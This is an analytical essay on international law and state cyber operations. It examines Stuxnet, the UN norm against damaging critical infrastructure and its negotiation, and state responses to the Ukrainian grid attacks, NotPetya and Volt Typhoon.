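The most influential assessment came from the experts who wrote the first edition of the *Tallinn Manual* at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn. Michael Schmitt, who led the project, said the group agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force but split on whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack. The law professor Dan Joyner quoted Schmitt's account in *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran*, published by Arms Control Law in March 2013. Joyner thought Stuxnet was illegal force but fell short of an armed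 attack.

Joyner also considered how Iran could lawfully have responded. He argued that closing the Strait of Hormuz to all shipping would have been disproportionate. Seizing some American and Israeli merchant ships as compensation might have been a lawful countermeasure, because it would have put pressure on the responsible states without using force. He added that such seizures would be very unwise and could lead to war.

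The experts' unanimity is good evidence of how specialists read the law, but it does not show what governments think. NATO, the International Committee of the Red Cross and US Cyber Command sent observers to the drafting, but the outcome bound none of them. "States make law, not scholars," Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013). Foltz (2012), writing in an American military journal, likewise thought the practical question was how states would choose to characterize such an operation.

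*The Next Battlefield is in Cyberspace* reports a consensus among academics that Stuxnet was probably a use of force, as the Tallinn experts had concluded, but leaves open whether it was also an armed attack.

### What Iran alleged in 2012

Several lawyers have written that no state ever called Stuxnet a use of force, which seems hard to square with Salehi's speech. The answer depends on what he meant by the "principles" of the Charter. The international lawyer Marco Roscini took up this question a few weeks after the speech, in Arms Control Law's *Did Stuxnet breach the UN Charter’s ‘Principles’?*

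The principles in Article 2 of the Charter include the ban on force and the sovereign equality of states, from which lawyers derive the ban on intervention. Salehi called the attacks illegal without saying which rule they had broken, so he could have meant either ban. Iran thus condemned Stuxnet as unlawful but never clearly described it as force.

Roscini showed that the choice between the two rules matters. If Stuxnet was a use of force, it was illegal even if Iran was breaking its own nuclear obligations, because a state may not use force as a countermeasure. The attackers also could not easily claim self-defense because, in his view, even if Iran was building nuclear weapons, it would not have committed an armed attack until it used them.

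If Stuxnet did not amount to a use of force, the attackers could have defended it as a countermeasure against Iranian violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would have needed to show that Iran had violated the treaty and that they were entitled to respond. They would also have had to answer the argument that the treaty system has its own means of enforcement, which might rule out unilateral action.

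The Security Council's demand slightly strengthens this second defense. After 2006 Iran was no longer legally free to enrich uranium, so enrichment was arguably not a matter for Iran alone. But the Council had chosen to apply pressure through sanctions and had not authorized anyone to break centrifuges.

Iran therefore had a good legal reason to call Stuxnet "force", since doing so would have made its own nuclear record irrelevant. It has been more specific at other times. In April 2021, after another act of sabotage at Natanz, its envoy to the IAEA invoked the rule against any "armed attack" on peaceful nuclear facilities, in a message that The Iran Primer reproduced. When Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, Iran's letter to the UN cited Article 2(4), the ban on force. Its vagueness in 2012 looks like a choice, or at least a failure to think the legal case through.

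### Why governments kept quiet

Embarrassment explains much of what Iran said about Stuxnet in 2010. Baezner and Robin write that the attack made the state look weak for failing to secure its infrastructure, and that the government seemed unsure how to respond. But playing down the damage weakened Iran's legal case, because whether an operation counts as force depends largely on how much harm it does. Roscini made this point in a comment on Arms Control Law, noting that Iran itself had claimed there was little or no damage. Embarrassment explains less about why Iran raised the matter before the whole UN in 2012, and it doesn't explain why other governments stayed silent.

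Roscini thought that a shortage of proof would also have deterred Iran from taking countermeasures, because the evidence against the United States and Israel was circumstantial and well below an acceptable standard. Joyner considered the link fairly well established after officials had talked to The New York Times, and he doubted that anyone could expect much more confirmation. A victim needs to know who attacked it before it can retaliate lawfully, but not before it can say what kind of act it has suffered. Salehi accused unnamed states of terrorism, so he could also have accused them of using force. Lack of proof better explains the reactions of third countries, which would have been taking sides on the basis of press reports.

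Fear of escalation is harder to test because governments rarely admit to it, but the context of the speech gives some support. The day before, Israel's prime minister had drawn a "red line" for Iran's nuclear program, and Iran answered that it reserved the right to retaliate with full force against any attack. If Iran had then called Stuxnet an attack, people would have asked why it had not retaliated. A word like "terrorism" let Iran condemn the operation without committing itself to a response.

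Many governments probably also approved of the result. Israel had been ready to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, and Baezner and Robin conclude that Stuxnet eased regional tensions because neighboring countries no longer saw Iran's nuclear program as an immediate threat. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis 2012) argues that calling the operation cyberwar was an exaggeration, and that sabotage is not always an act of war even when it involves force. Governments that were relieved to see the program slowed had no reason to press the legal point. This explanation fits the United States' allies better than the nonaligned countries, whose joint statement backed Iran's position in general terms.

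The last explanation is that states wanted to be able to do the same. David Fidler, an American law professor, argued in 2011 that the large cyber powers were quietly raising the threshold for what counts as force to leave themselves room to operate. China, Russia and the United States were all expanding their offensive capabilities, and none of them had protested. American practice since then is consistent with this. In 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told the Senate that the US criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified. A state that keeps its criteria secret can condemn one operation and carry out a similar one without obviously contradicting itself.

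Iran may have come to value the same freedom. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with flooding US bank websites with traffic, in a campaign that was under way the month Salehi spoke.

Each of the five motives probably influenced some governments. Embarrassment and caution fit Iran best, while sympathy fits the Western allies and self-interest fits the major powers. The evidence for each motive is indirect, because governments that keep quiet seldom explain why. A government could have kept quiet for any of these reasons while believing that Stuxnet was illegal.

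### When silence counts as consent

Silence can have legal effects between states. In 1962 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Cambodia and Thailand over a temple on their border. Decades earlier, Thailand had received a map that put the temple in Cambodia and had not objected. The court treated this silence as acceptance because the circumstances had called for a reaction within a reasonable time.

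The test for customary law is similar. In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, concluded that states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law. This holds only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Fidler believed that states' silence about Stuxnet had legal significance. He applied the usual criteria, such as means, damage, duration and intent, and found a plausible case that Stuxnet was an illegal use of force and even an armed attack. But no state, including Iran, had invoked the rules on force, although the same damage from a bomb would have brought immediate accusations. He wrote that international lawyers generally take silence as acquiescence, so states seemed to be placing Stuxnet below the threshold for those rules.

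His article appeared in the summer of 2011, before Salehi's speech, and the speech weakens its argument. Iran, the state most directly affected, had now protested, though vaguely, so its earlier silence can hardly count as a waiver. The silence of third states is a separate matter, because Stuxnet had not damaged their property and they had no clear duty to comment.

Governments also had no legal claim to accept or reject, whereas Thailand had a map it could have rejected. The states behind Stuxnet neither admitted the operation nor claimed a right to carry it out, so a government that wanted to object would first have had to establish what had happened and who had done it. Stuxnet was also a single operation, which is weak evidence of a practice "over time".

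Governments' general statements also point the other way. Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, said in a speech ten days before Salehi's that cyber activities causing death, injury or significant destruction would likely be a use of force. Israel's official position is that cyber operations can amount to force, and that the Charter's usual limits then apply. Gary Corn described this position for The MirYam Institute and then asked how it fitted the alleged operations at Natanz, all of which had done some physical harm. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, there has been little sincere objection to applying the rules on force to cyber operations that cause physical damage. The disputes are about operations with other effects.

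The better reading is therefore that the silence did not make attacks like Stuxnet lawful. But it left governments that suffer similar sabotage today without a precedent in which other states clearly condemned such an attack as a use of force. They can still cite the UN Charter and the opinion of the Tallinn experts.

### Later operations

Governments have behaved in much the same way since. In 2018 the legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany published a study of whether states were following the rules in the *Tallinn Manual*, based on eleven later cyber operations. They found that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept those rules, and that some states were more interested than others in making the law more certain. Both victims and suspected attackers tended to say nothing or respond ambiguously.

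The study describes three habits behind this. States treat international law as optional, invoking it when it suits them. They conduct some operations openly and others without acknowledgment, and apply different informal rules to each. They also grade incidents by seriousness and respond to only some.

The United States responded to the operation against American banks by asking other countries for help in stopping the traffic, and in 2016 it announced criminal charges against the seven Iranians. The attorney general spoke of attempts to "sabotage American financial institutions", and another official spoke of calculated attacks by groups tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Prosecutors could make these accusations under domestic criminal law without the government having to decide whether Iran had broken international law. Iran had been similarly evasive about Natanz, although the damage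 there was physical.

Eleven cases are a small sample, and they include only operations that became public. States presumably say even less about the others. Lianne Boer, another legal scholar, objected that the *Tallinn Manual* is meant to record the law as it stood on a particular date, so comparing state conduct with it is almost bound to reveal a gap. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it does not affect the finding that governments avoid legal language.

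Efrony and Shany thought this might change as states came to need coordinated responses to cyberattacks, because governments that act together need an agreed description of the attack. Iran's language has become more specific. In June 2025, its Foreign Ministry accused Israel of attacking Iranian communication networks and data centers, and cited a UN General Assembly resolution on protecting critical infrastructure. In 2012, Salehi could not have appealed to the norm against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, because UN experts did not agree on it until 2015.

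## The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure

In 2015 a UN expert group recommended eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The norm in paragraph 13(f) of its report comes closest to describing an attack like Stuxnet. Under this norm, a state should not carry out or knowingly support digital activity that breaks its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the services it provides to the public.

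*Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history of the UN talks, found no record of any state explicitly opposing the eleven norms. Governments agree much less about what the norm against damaging critical infrastructure requires, mainly because it applies only to activity that already breaks international law.

### How the experts reached agreement

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution on the security risks of new information technologies. In 2002 the General Assembly asked for a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has members from a limited number of states and reports only by consensus. The first group, with 15 members, met in 2004 and 2005 but produced no report. Its members disagreed about how to describe the military use of these technologies and about whether security meant protecting only computers and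 networks or also controlling the information that crosses borders.

By the time a second group met in 2009, Estonia had suffered cyberattacks in 2007 and Russia had used cyber operations in its 2008 war with Georgia. *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* (Henriksen, 2019) suggests that these events made governments more aware that a digital incident could lead to a real conflict. The group's short 2010 report contained no specific norms but recommended that states start discussing some, partly to protect national and international infrastructure.

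The third group agreed in 2013 that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do with digital technology. The United States had held this view publicly since 2011, while China had stressed how hard it would be to apply existing law.

The fourth group had experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Israel, Russia and China, but not Iran. It met four times between July 2014 and June 2015. The United States had been promoting a short list of peacetime norms, and Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, credits it with getting three of them adopted. One was the infrastructure norm. Another protects computer emergency response teams, the specialists who handle serious incidents for a country or an industry. Under the third, states should help another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

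At Russia's request, the group also added a late passage saying that states should substantiate their accusations against one another. Russia, China and four Central Asian countries had proposed their own code of conduct, but the group only noted it. Grigsby expected each side to claim victory, with the Americans pointing to their norms and the Russians describing the norms as a step toward new international law.

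The General Assembly welcomed the report later in 2015 without a vote and called on all UN members to be guided by it. According to Global Partners Digital's *Unpacking the GGE's framework on responsible state behaviour*, the G7, the G20, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) later endorsed the norms. These endorsements gave the work of 20 experts much wider political backing but did not make it binding.

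### The wording, phrase by phrase

The experts negotiated in private, so the public record seldom shows who asked for which wording. The full text is in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015).

The norm concerns activity that a state should not "conduct or knowingly support". This wording may have come from the United States. *UN Body Considers International Cyber Norms* (Maurer 2016) recounts that the United States and China used the same words in September 2015, when they promised each other not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. "Conduct" covers operations by a state's own agencies. "Knowingly support" covers help to others, such as giving a criminal group money, tools or a list of targets. It doesn't cover help that a government gives without knowing how the recipient will use it. It also doesn't cover merely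 tolerating hackers on a state's territory, which another of the eleven norms, 13(c), addresses.

The phrase "ICT activity" limits the norm to digital means. ICT, the UN's usual term, stands for information and communications technologies. The norm does not cover bombing a power station, although the UN Charter may well prohibit that.

The norm also requires that the operation be "contrary to its obligations under international law," so it doesn't apply to an operation that breaks no rule of international law, however much damage the operation does. Operations that breach the ban on force or on intervention meet this condition, but lawful self-defense and operations that the Security Council has authorized do not. The word "its" refers to the state that carries out the operation, and that state will be the first to judge what its obligations are.

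Grigsby does not say who wanted this condition. The summary at the front of the 2015 report describes the recommendation without it, and the norm on emergency response teams has no such condition. The experts therefore could have written an unconditional norm for critical infrastructure but chose not to. One plausible reason is that armed forces expect to disable some infrastructure in wartime, whereas few have plans that depend on attacking another country's emergency response team.

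The phrase "intentionally damages" clearly covers what Stuxnet did to centrifuges. It excludes accidents and probably also unintended damage to bystanders. It also excludes spying, and it excludes pre-positioning at least until the intruder uses the access. The experts did not define damage, so it is unclear whether erasing a utility's data would count.

The answer hardly matters in many such cases, because the norm also covers activity that "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of critical infrastructure. A blackout of a few hours counts even if nothing breaks. The grammar leaves unclear whether the impairment also has to be intentional. If it does, a government that releases badly controlled malware can say it never meant to stop a foreign hospital from working. Otherwise, carelessness is enough for a breach. Grigsby's paraphrase applies "intentionally" to both damaging and impairing,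 which is the more natural reading but not the only possible one.

The last phrase, "to provide services to the public", narrows the part about impairment, which would not cover temporarily jamming the computers of an installation that serves only the army. On a strict reading, the phrase does not narrow the part about intentional damage. The enrichment plant at Natanz supplied no service to ordinary Iranians, so interrupting its work for a day would probably not violate the norm. Breaking a thousand of its centrifuges could, if Iran regarded the plant as critical and the operation was unlawful.

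### Does the norm add anything to the law?

On one reading, the norm only restates existing law, because it covers unlawful operations, which states already had to avoid. The experts supported this reading in paragraph 10 of the 2015 report, where they wrote that norms are not meant to restrict anything the law allows. Grigsby found it hard to see what the norm clarified, since Article 2(4) of the UN Charter already bans the use of force.

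On the other reading, the norm adds a political commitment to leave a particular class of targets alone. *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019), published by the Geneva-based foundation ICT4Peace, argued that such restraint matters more because states disagree about how the law applies. The foundation asked governments, especially those with offensive capabilities, to confirm publicly that they would respect the norm. Commentary that takes this view often leaves out the legal condition. One example is *States Should Not Attack Critical Infrastructure, National Emergency Response Teams*, a summary published by CCDCOE, the cyber defense center in Tallinn.

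Later UN texts support both readings. In 2021 the first Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) repeated that norms do not limit lawful action, but it added that they give "additional specific guidance" on responsible conduct, as an excerpt in the Cyber Policy Portal shows. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), issued by a new GGE, gives guidance on all eleven norms. It encourages governments to ensure that any operation that may affect another state's infrastructure is consistent with the norm and also complies with international law. Listing both tests suggests that they are not identical.

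The practical difference between the readings depends on how much the law already forbids. Suppose a state secretly shuts down a foreign railway's ticketing system for a day, breaks no equipment and makes no demand. The intrusion is unlawful on the strict French view of sovereignty, so the norm applies. On the British view, it may break no rule, in which case the norm doesn't apply. Without the legal condition, the norm would cover the operation on either view, provided the railway was critical infrastructure.

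The condition matters less for graver attacks. At a 2023 panel on nuclear plants, the international lawyer Priya Urs argued that disrupting nuclear energy production would be coercive because it would stop a state from carrying out its own energy policy. The operation would then be a prohibited intervention, which Britain also considers unlawful. Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity of Civilian Nuclear Infrastructure* (2023), the source for this account, is an automatically generated summary, so the details of the argument may be less reliable than its general direction.

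The first reading fits the text better, because the experts included the condition and a reader can't ignore it. But Grigsby's comparison with Article 2(4) is too narrow, because the norm also covers unlawful operations that fall short of force. The norm also changes what a government has to argue if others catch it disabling a foreign power grid. The government cannot easily claim that grids are ordinary targets. Although covert operators usually prefer not to explain their operations, it has to either deny this one or explain why it was lawful.

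### The collapse of 2017 and the guidance of 2021

Because the norm includes a legal condition, it would be clearer if states agreed on the law. A fifth GGE, with 25 members, tried to make progress toward agreement but failed in June 2017. According to Henriksen, the obstacle was the draft's explicit references to self-defense, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Cuba rejected the draft, and apparently China and Russia did too.

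Cuba's representative said the draft would turn cyberspace into "a theater of military operations" and let powerful states punish weaker ones on the pretext of a cyberattack. Henriksen finds the objection to self-defense difficult to accept, because the 2015 group had already affirmed that the whole UN Charter applies, and self-defense is part of the Charter. He has more sympathy for the worry about militarization, since many countries have placed their cyber units under military command.

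The failure left the eleven norms in place, but it also left governments free to keep disagreeing about which attacks on infrastructure are unlawful and therefore covered.

The UN started two parallel processes, a sixth GGE with 25 members and the first OEWG, although Henriksen had expected states to turn away from global talks and toward regional agreements between like-minded governments. Both processes reached consensus in 2021. The GGE kept the wording of the norms but wrote several paragraphs of explanation for each, which diplomats call an "additional layer of understanding". On the infrastructure norm, the experts warned that damage can spread across a region or the world and escalate into conflict, but they did not say what the legal condition excludes.

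The norm's text doesn't specify whose infrastructure a state should spare, so a literal reader could apply it to a government that shuts down its own country's networks. The 2021 guidance settled this smaller point by referring to operations that may affect infrastructure or essential services "in another State".

### Which infrastructure is critical

The 2021 guidance lets each state decide which infrastructure or sectors within its jurisdiction are critical. The OEWG agreed that this choice is each state's prerogative, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

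The GGE's examples of critical infrastructure included health care, energy, water and sanitation, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections. It also mentioned infrastructure that serves several countries, such as the technical systems that keep the internet available. The experts added that they did not condone attacks on sectors left off the list.

National lists of critical sectors differ a great deal. Grigsby counted sixteen sectors in the United States in 2015, thirteen in Japan, ten in Canada and nine in Germany. Some of these are very broad. The American category of commercial facilities includes film studios, so North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures was probably an attack on critical infrastructure by American standards. In an earlier study, Kastelic gave the example of a country that earns much of its income from tourism, which might call the systems behind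 its tourist industry critical, while most other countries would not.

Eviatar Matania, then head of Israel's National Cyber Bureau, thought this made the norm unworkable. Maurer quotes his complaint that some countries "will define everything as critical". If almost every large company counts as critical infrastructure, almost any disruptive operation affects it, and accusing a state of breaking the norm carries less weight.

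The legal condition partly solves this problem. A government can list film studios as critical infrastructure, but an attack on one breaches the norm only if it is unlawful for some other reason. The condition therefore keeps states from extending the norm to anything they choose, although it also weakens protection for power grids.

Attackers may also not know which infrastructure the other side has designated as critical. The 2015 group recommended that states voluntarily share their categories of critical infrastructure, and the CyberPeace Institute, which tracks attacks on hospitals and aid organizations, has urged them to do so. Publishing the categories should be fairly safe, since it need not reveal which individual sites matter most. Without publication, a government could claim after an attack that it had already considered the target critical, and the attacker could reply that the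 government had never disclosed this.

States have come closest to agreement on health care. Both groups wrote their 2021 reports during the pandemic, and both singled out medical facilities. In the second OEWG, which met from 2021 to 2025, India, the Netherlands and Canada emphasized the core systems of the internet. The Netherlands and Singapore mentioned elections, and Israel, Singapore and Bangladesh mentioned civil aviation. These speeches do not amend the norm, but they show which attacks are likely to draw the widest criticism. States have barely begun to address whether AI data centers belong among these sectors.

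### War and peace

The norm's text does not include the word "peacetime", so the norm seems to apply in war as well, subject to the legal condition. However, Maurer describes it as a peacetime commitment, and the American proposal was for peacetime norms.

The law of armed conflict protects civilian objects but allows attacks on military objectives, which can include a power station that supplies an army. An attack that complied with that law, in a war the attacker was entitled to fight, would not breach the norm. A digital attack on a purely civilian water plant would be unlawful and breach the norm.

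Until recently, some states resisted even naming the relevant law. China blocked any mention of humanitarian principles in the 2013 report because it feared that mentioning them would legitimize armed conflict in cyberspace. The 2015 report referred to "humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction", but so vaguely that Grigsby could not tell whether the group had agreed that these principles applied.

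In practice, many governments speak as if the norms still apply during war. Kastelic lists Ukraine, the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, China and Russia among the states that cited incidents in armed conflicts as examples of states not following the norms. They were presumably referring to different conflicts and blaming different states.

Pakistan wants a stricter rule that would put critical infrastructure, especially health care, energy and water, off-limits in peace and in conflict. Its delegate called for clear international commitments to this in July 2026, according to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Taken literally, the rule would protect a power station from malware more than the law of armed conflict protects it from missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the same meeting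 that digital operations in recent wars had disabled civilian services, including power, water and banking, even when they caused no physical damage.

### Protecting infrastructure and asking for help

Two companion norms cover what states should do for potential victims. One of them, 13(g), says that states should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure. The 2021 guidance leaves the choice of measures to each government and refers to General Assembly resolution 58/199 for a list of possible steps. The experts noted that some countries host infrastructure that serves a whole region, and suggested that these countries work with its owners and operators across borders. Even without a cyberattack, a failure in one country can affect many others. In 2006 a fault in Germany's electricity grid cut power to about 15 million households in 20 countries.

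Under norm 13(h), a state should respond to appropriate requests from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. Kastelic's *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure* explains that the norm covers two kinds of request. A request for assistance can go to any country, which might offer technical advice or help limit the consequences. A request for mitigation goes to the country the attack is coming from, which should take reasonable measures to stop the attack or keep the malicious code from spreading.

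The 2021 experts wrote that a state receiving either request should offer what it can reasonably provide, and that others should not expect it to guarantee a result. They also suggested standard forms, so that a request would contain at least the information the recipient needs.

Grigsby considered the norm on assistance one of the group's more important results, although it may look banal. National response teams sometimes waited days for a counterpart to answer while the malicious traffic continued. Many of the designated contacts in the G8's network for fighting cybercrime did not answer the phone. States have since created a global directory of contact points through the OEWG, which should make it easier to find the right person.

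These companion norms apply whether or not the attack was unlawful. The victim can ask for help without first proving that the operation broke international law or that a government was behind it. This makes 13(h) easier to use in an emergency than the infrastructure norm, although a state that had ordered the attack would be unlikely to help.

### Voluntary norms or a treaty

The second OEWG spent much of its time on whether states should carry out the existing norms or negotiate new rules. Delegations spoke more than 800 times about norms over its eleven sessions. Kastelic's record of these speeches shows how six governments with a particular interest in the subject approached it:

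| State | Existing norms or new rules | Related positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Carry out existing norms, no new treaty | Expand the 2021 guidance on critical infrastructure |
| United Kingdom | Carry out existing norms | Curb the spread of commercial hacking tools |
| Netherlands | Carry out existing norms, with attention to human rights | Consider effects across borders; treat preventing attacks from one's territory as a legal duty |
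| Russia | Negotiate a treaty | Require indisputable technical proof for accusations |
| China | Develop new norms alongside existing ones | Create an impartial international body for attribution |
| Iran | Add norms and negotiate a treaty | Question the legitimacy of norms that so few states wrote |

States' positions on the infrastructure norm mostly follow from these general views. The United States wants more explanation of a text it largely proposed. Iran has a fair complaint about the process, because it was in neither the group that wrote the norms in 2015 nor the one that explained them in 2021. But Iran could speak in both OEWGs, and the General Assembly has repeatedly supported the norms.

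Russia argued that voluntary norms cannot keep the peace and mainly benefit countries with advanced digital capabilities. It proposed a UN convention on international information security, with Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela as cosponsors. Pakistan and Iran also supported a binding agreement. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States replied that the real problem was states not complying with existing rules.

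That reply has some merit, since a government willing to ignore a norm it has endorsed may ignore a treaty too. But breaking a treaty would be unlawful, so the victim could respond with countermeasures. A treaty would add this option only if it prohibited attacks on critical infrastructure outright. If its drafters copied the condition from 13(f), it would ban only operations that were already illegal, and victims of those can already take countermeasures.

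Some countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and South Africa, thought that states could work on both new and existing norms. The OEWG agreed in its 2022 progress report that the two were compatible. China made the same argument, but it also joined Russia, Iran and eight other states in a statement on the final report. Kastelic lists this statement among those in which states looked forward to talks on a new legal regime.

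The group finished in July 2025 without agreeing on any new norm or completing its checklist of practical steps for carrying out the existing ones. Russia, Egypt and the United States had reservations about the checklist, and Cuba and Iran opposed it. States agreed to continue the work in a permanent body.

### The permanent forum in 2026

That body is the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in New York on July 20–24, 2026. It has no end date and will review its working methods every five years. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* concludes that it has inherited the eleven norms and the old dispute over a treaty. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new interpretation of the infrastructure norm or the removal of its legal condition.

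The speeches in July raised familiar issues. The Russian delegation pressed for binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that also supports them. Armenia said the 2015 norms and the 2021 guidance were important and was open to adding voluntary norms by consensus. Ghana reported that its law now recognizes thirteen sectors of critical information infrastructure. Ghana and Bangladesh were concerned about the undersea cables that their internet connections depend on.

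The decisions EU Cyber Direct describes were procedural, such as those on the agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenary sessions. EU Cyber Direct expects the Mechanism to achieve more by working out how existing norms apply to particular threats, including attacks on critical infrastructure, than by writing new norms.

That work would fall to a group on specific security challenges, one of two thematic groups due to meet for the first time on December 7–11, 2026. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, from the Berlin think tank interface, proposes that this group spend its first two years on critical infrastructure. The people who run and defend such infrastructure may have trouble taking part. In the Mechanism's first round of accreditation, governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied, without having to give a reason. According to EU Cyber Direct, many of those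 blocked were network operators, incident responders and researchers.

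## Power grids, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon: the norm in practice since 2015

States have repeatedly attacked or broken into one another's power grids and other essential services since UN experts agreed on the infrastructure norm in 2015. Western governments now name attackers sooner, and in 2026 several cited UN norms when they did. But the penalties have been light, and where attackers have held back, other motives explain their restraint at least as well as the norm does.

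### Ukraine's power grid

On December 23, 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. After months inside the networks of three regional power companies, they used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) reports that the attack affected roughly 225,000 customers, while ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) gives a figure of more than 230,000 people.

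Repair crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The attackers had also overwritten the software in some of the equipment, so the companies had to run parts of their grids manually for months. In December 2016 the hackers attacked a transmission station near Kyiv. This time they used malware that could send commands to the equipment by itself, and part of the capital lost power for about an hour.

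These attacks closely fit the norm's wording. They impaired a grid that served the public, and Russia would probably have struggled to defend them as lawful. They were either part of the war in eastern Ukraine that Russia had been backing since 2014, in which case they hit a mainly civilian system, or sabotage against a neighboring country. Russia denied involvement, so it never had to say whether the attacks were part of that war.

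Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days. The US government sent investigators and published technical findings two months later, but did not name a culprit. Most Western accusations came in 2020. That July, the EU imposed sanctions on a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, that security researchers call Sandworm. In October, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers. The EU acted under its own sanctions law and the prosecutors under US criminal law, so neither had to decide whether Russia had violated the norm.

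These measures didn't stop Sandworm. In RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel describes how the unit coordinated power cuts with Russian missile strikes on Ukraine in 2022. It then used wipers, programs that erase data, to add to the damage.

### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, Sandworm released malware in Ukraine that spread around the world within hours. Companies came to call it NotPetya because it resembled older ransomware named Petya. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) reconstructs how it worked.

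The attackers took over the update server of M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting program in Ukraine, and hid their code in an update. The code collected each user's official company number, so the attackers could see which organizations they had reached. Once inside a network, NotPetya stole passwords from one computer's memory and used them to infect others, even those with the latest security updates. It also exploited a Windows flaw with EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of.

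NotPetya then encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to start. Victims saw a ransom demand, but paying was pointless because nobody could reverse the encryption. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya on February 15, 2018, and several allies joined them. Britain condemned the attack's "indiscriminate design", and the White House called it reckless and indiscriminate. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, went further, saying that any malware that spreads "recklessly, without bounds" violates every expectation of proportionality. But as Kaminska and colleagues point out, no state formally said NotPetya had broken international law. This made the infrastructure norm awkward to cite, since it covers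 only operations that violate international law.

Washington announced sanctions a month later. The EU sanctions and American charges of 2020 covered NotPetya as well as the attacks on the grid.

Stuxnet had also copied itself to computers far outside its target, but it checked what equipment it had reached before doing any damage. The oil company Chevron found it on its systems and reported no harm. NotPetya had no such check, and Kaminska and colleagues propose a new norm based on this difference. Under it, states should design their operations so that they don't inflict damage indiscriminately, and a government that releases uncontrolled malware by mistake would also breach the norm. The proposal is attractive partly because outsiders can test compliance by analyzing the code, without knowing what the attacker intended.

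Such a norm would not replace the one on infrastructure, because it would allow a carefully aimed attack on a single city's waterworks. It would also allow Stuxnet, although Stuxnet broke about a thousand centrifuges. A worm that erased home computers around the world would violate the norm even without touching critical infrastructure.

In their 2018 statements about NotPetya, governments seem to have objected more to the attack's lack of control than to its target. Their slower response to the Ukrainian blackouts supports this reading. Those attacks were precise and hit infrastructure that any country would call critical, yet Western governments took years to blame anyone for them, compared with less than eight months for NotPetya. However, NotPetya also hurt companies in the accusing countries, including the American drugmaker Merck, and governments may simply complain sooner when their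 own countries are among the victims.

A rule on uncontrolled malware has had some wider support. Switzerland told the first OEWG in 2020 that states had recently used cyber tools "at random", and early drafts of the group's report listed automation as a concern. Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands backed that language, but it did not win consensus and went into the chair's summary instead of the final report.

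### Volt Typhoon and hidden access

In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies publicly identified Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they said worked for the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies added that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations in the United States and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed China wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

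The evidence for that purpose is circumstantial and rests mainly on the choice of targets, since a water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want. Interface even says that later disruption is the only possible goal, but it concedes in the same study that it is often impossible to tell whether an intruder intends to disrupt anything, and that the aim can change during an operation.

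Volt Typhoon has caused no known outage, and it has faced few consequences since it was exposed. Its main known loss was a network of hijacked home and office routers, which the FBI cleaned up with a court's permission. China denies involvement, and in 2024 its national virus response center published reports that attributed Volt Typhoon to ransomware criminals and accused American agencies of inventing the Chinese connection. But in April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had made indirect remarks that the Americans present took as an admission and as a warning over Taiwan.

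It is doubtful that pre-positioning breaches the infrastructure norm, because the norm covers damaging infrastructure or impairing its use. The foundation ICT4Peace declared that installing malware in civilian power grids is contrary to the norm, but it offered no argument from the norm's text. One could argue that a control system with an intruder inside is already impaired because its owner can no longer rely on it, but the same argument would apply to most spying, which states tolerate.

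A better argument starts from the UN Charter, which prohibits both the threat and the use of force. Interface thinks pre-positioning may amount to such a threat. But a threat normally has to reach the other side, and Volt Typhoon was trying to stay hidden. The remarks in Geneva would strengthen the case if the American account of them is accurate. Even then, the argument would only satisfy the norm's legal condition. Pre-positioning defeats much of the norm's purpose, but it doesn't breach the text because it causes no damage or impairment.

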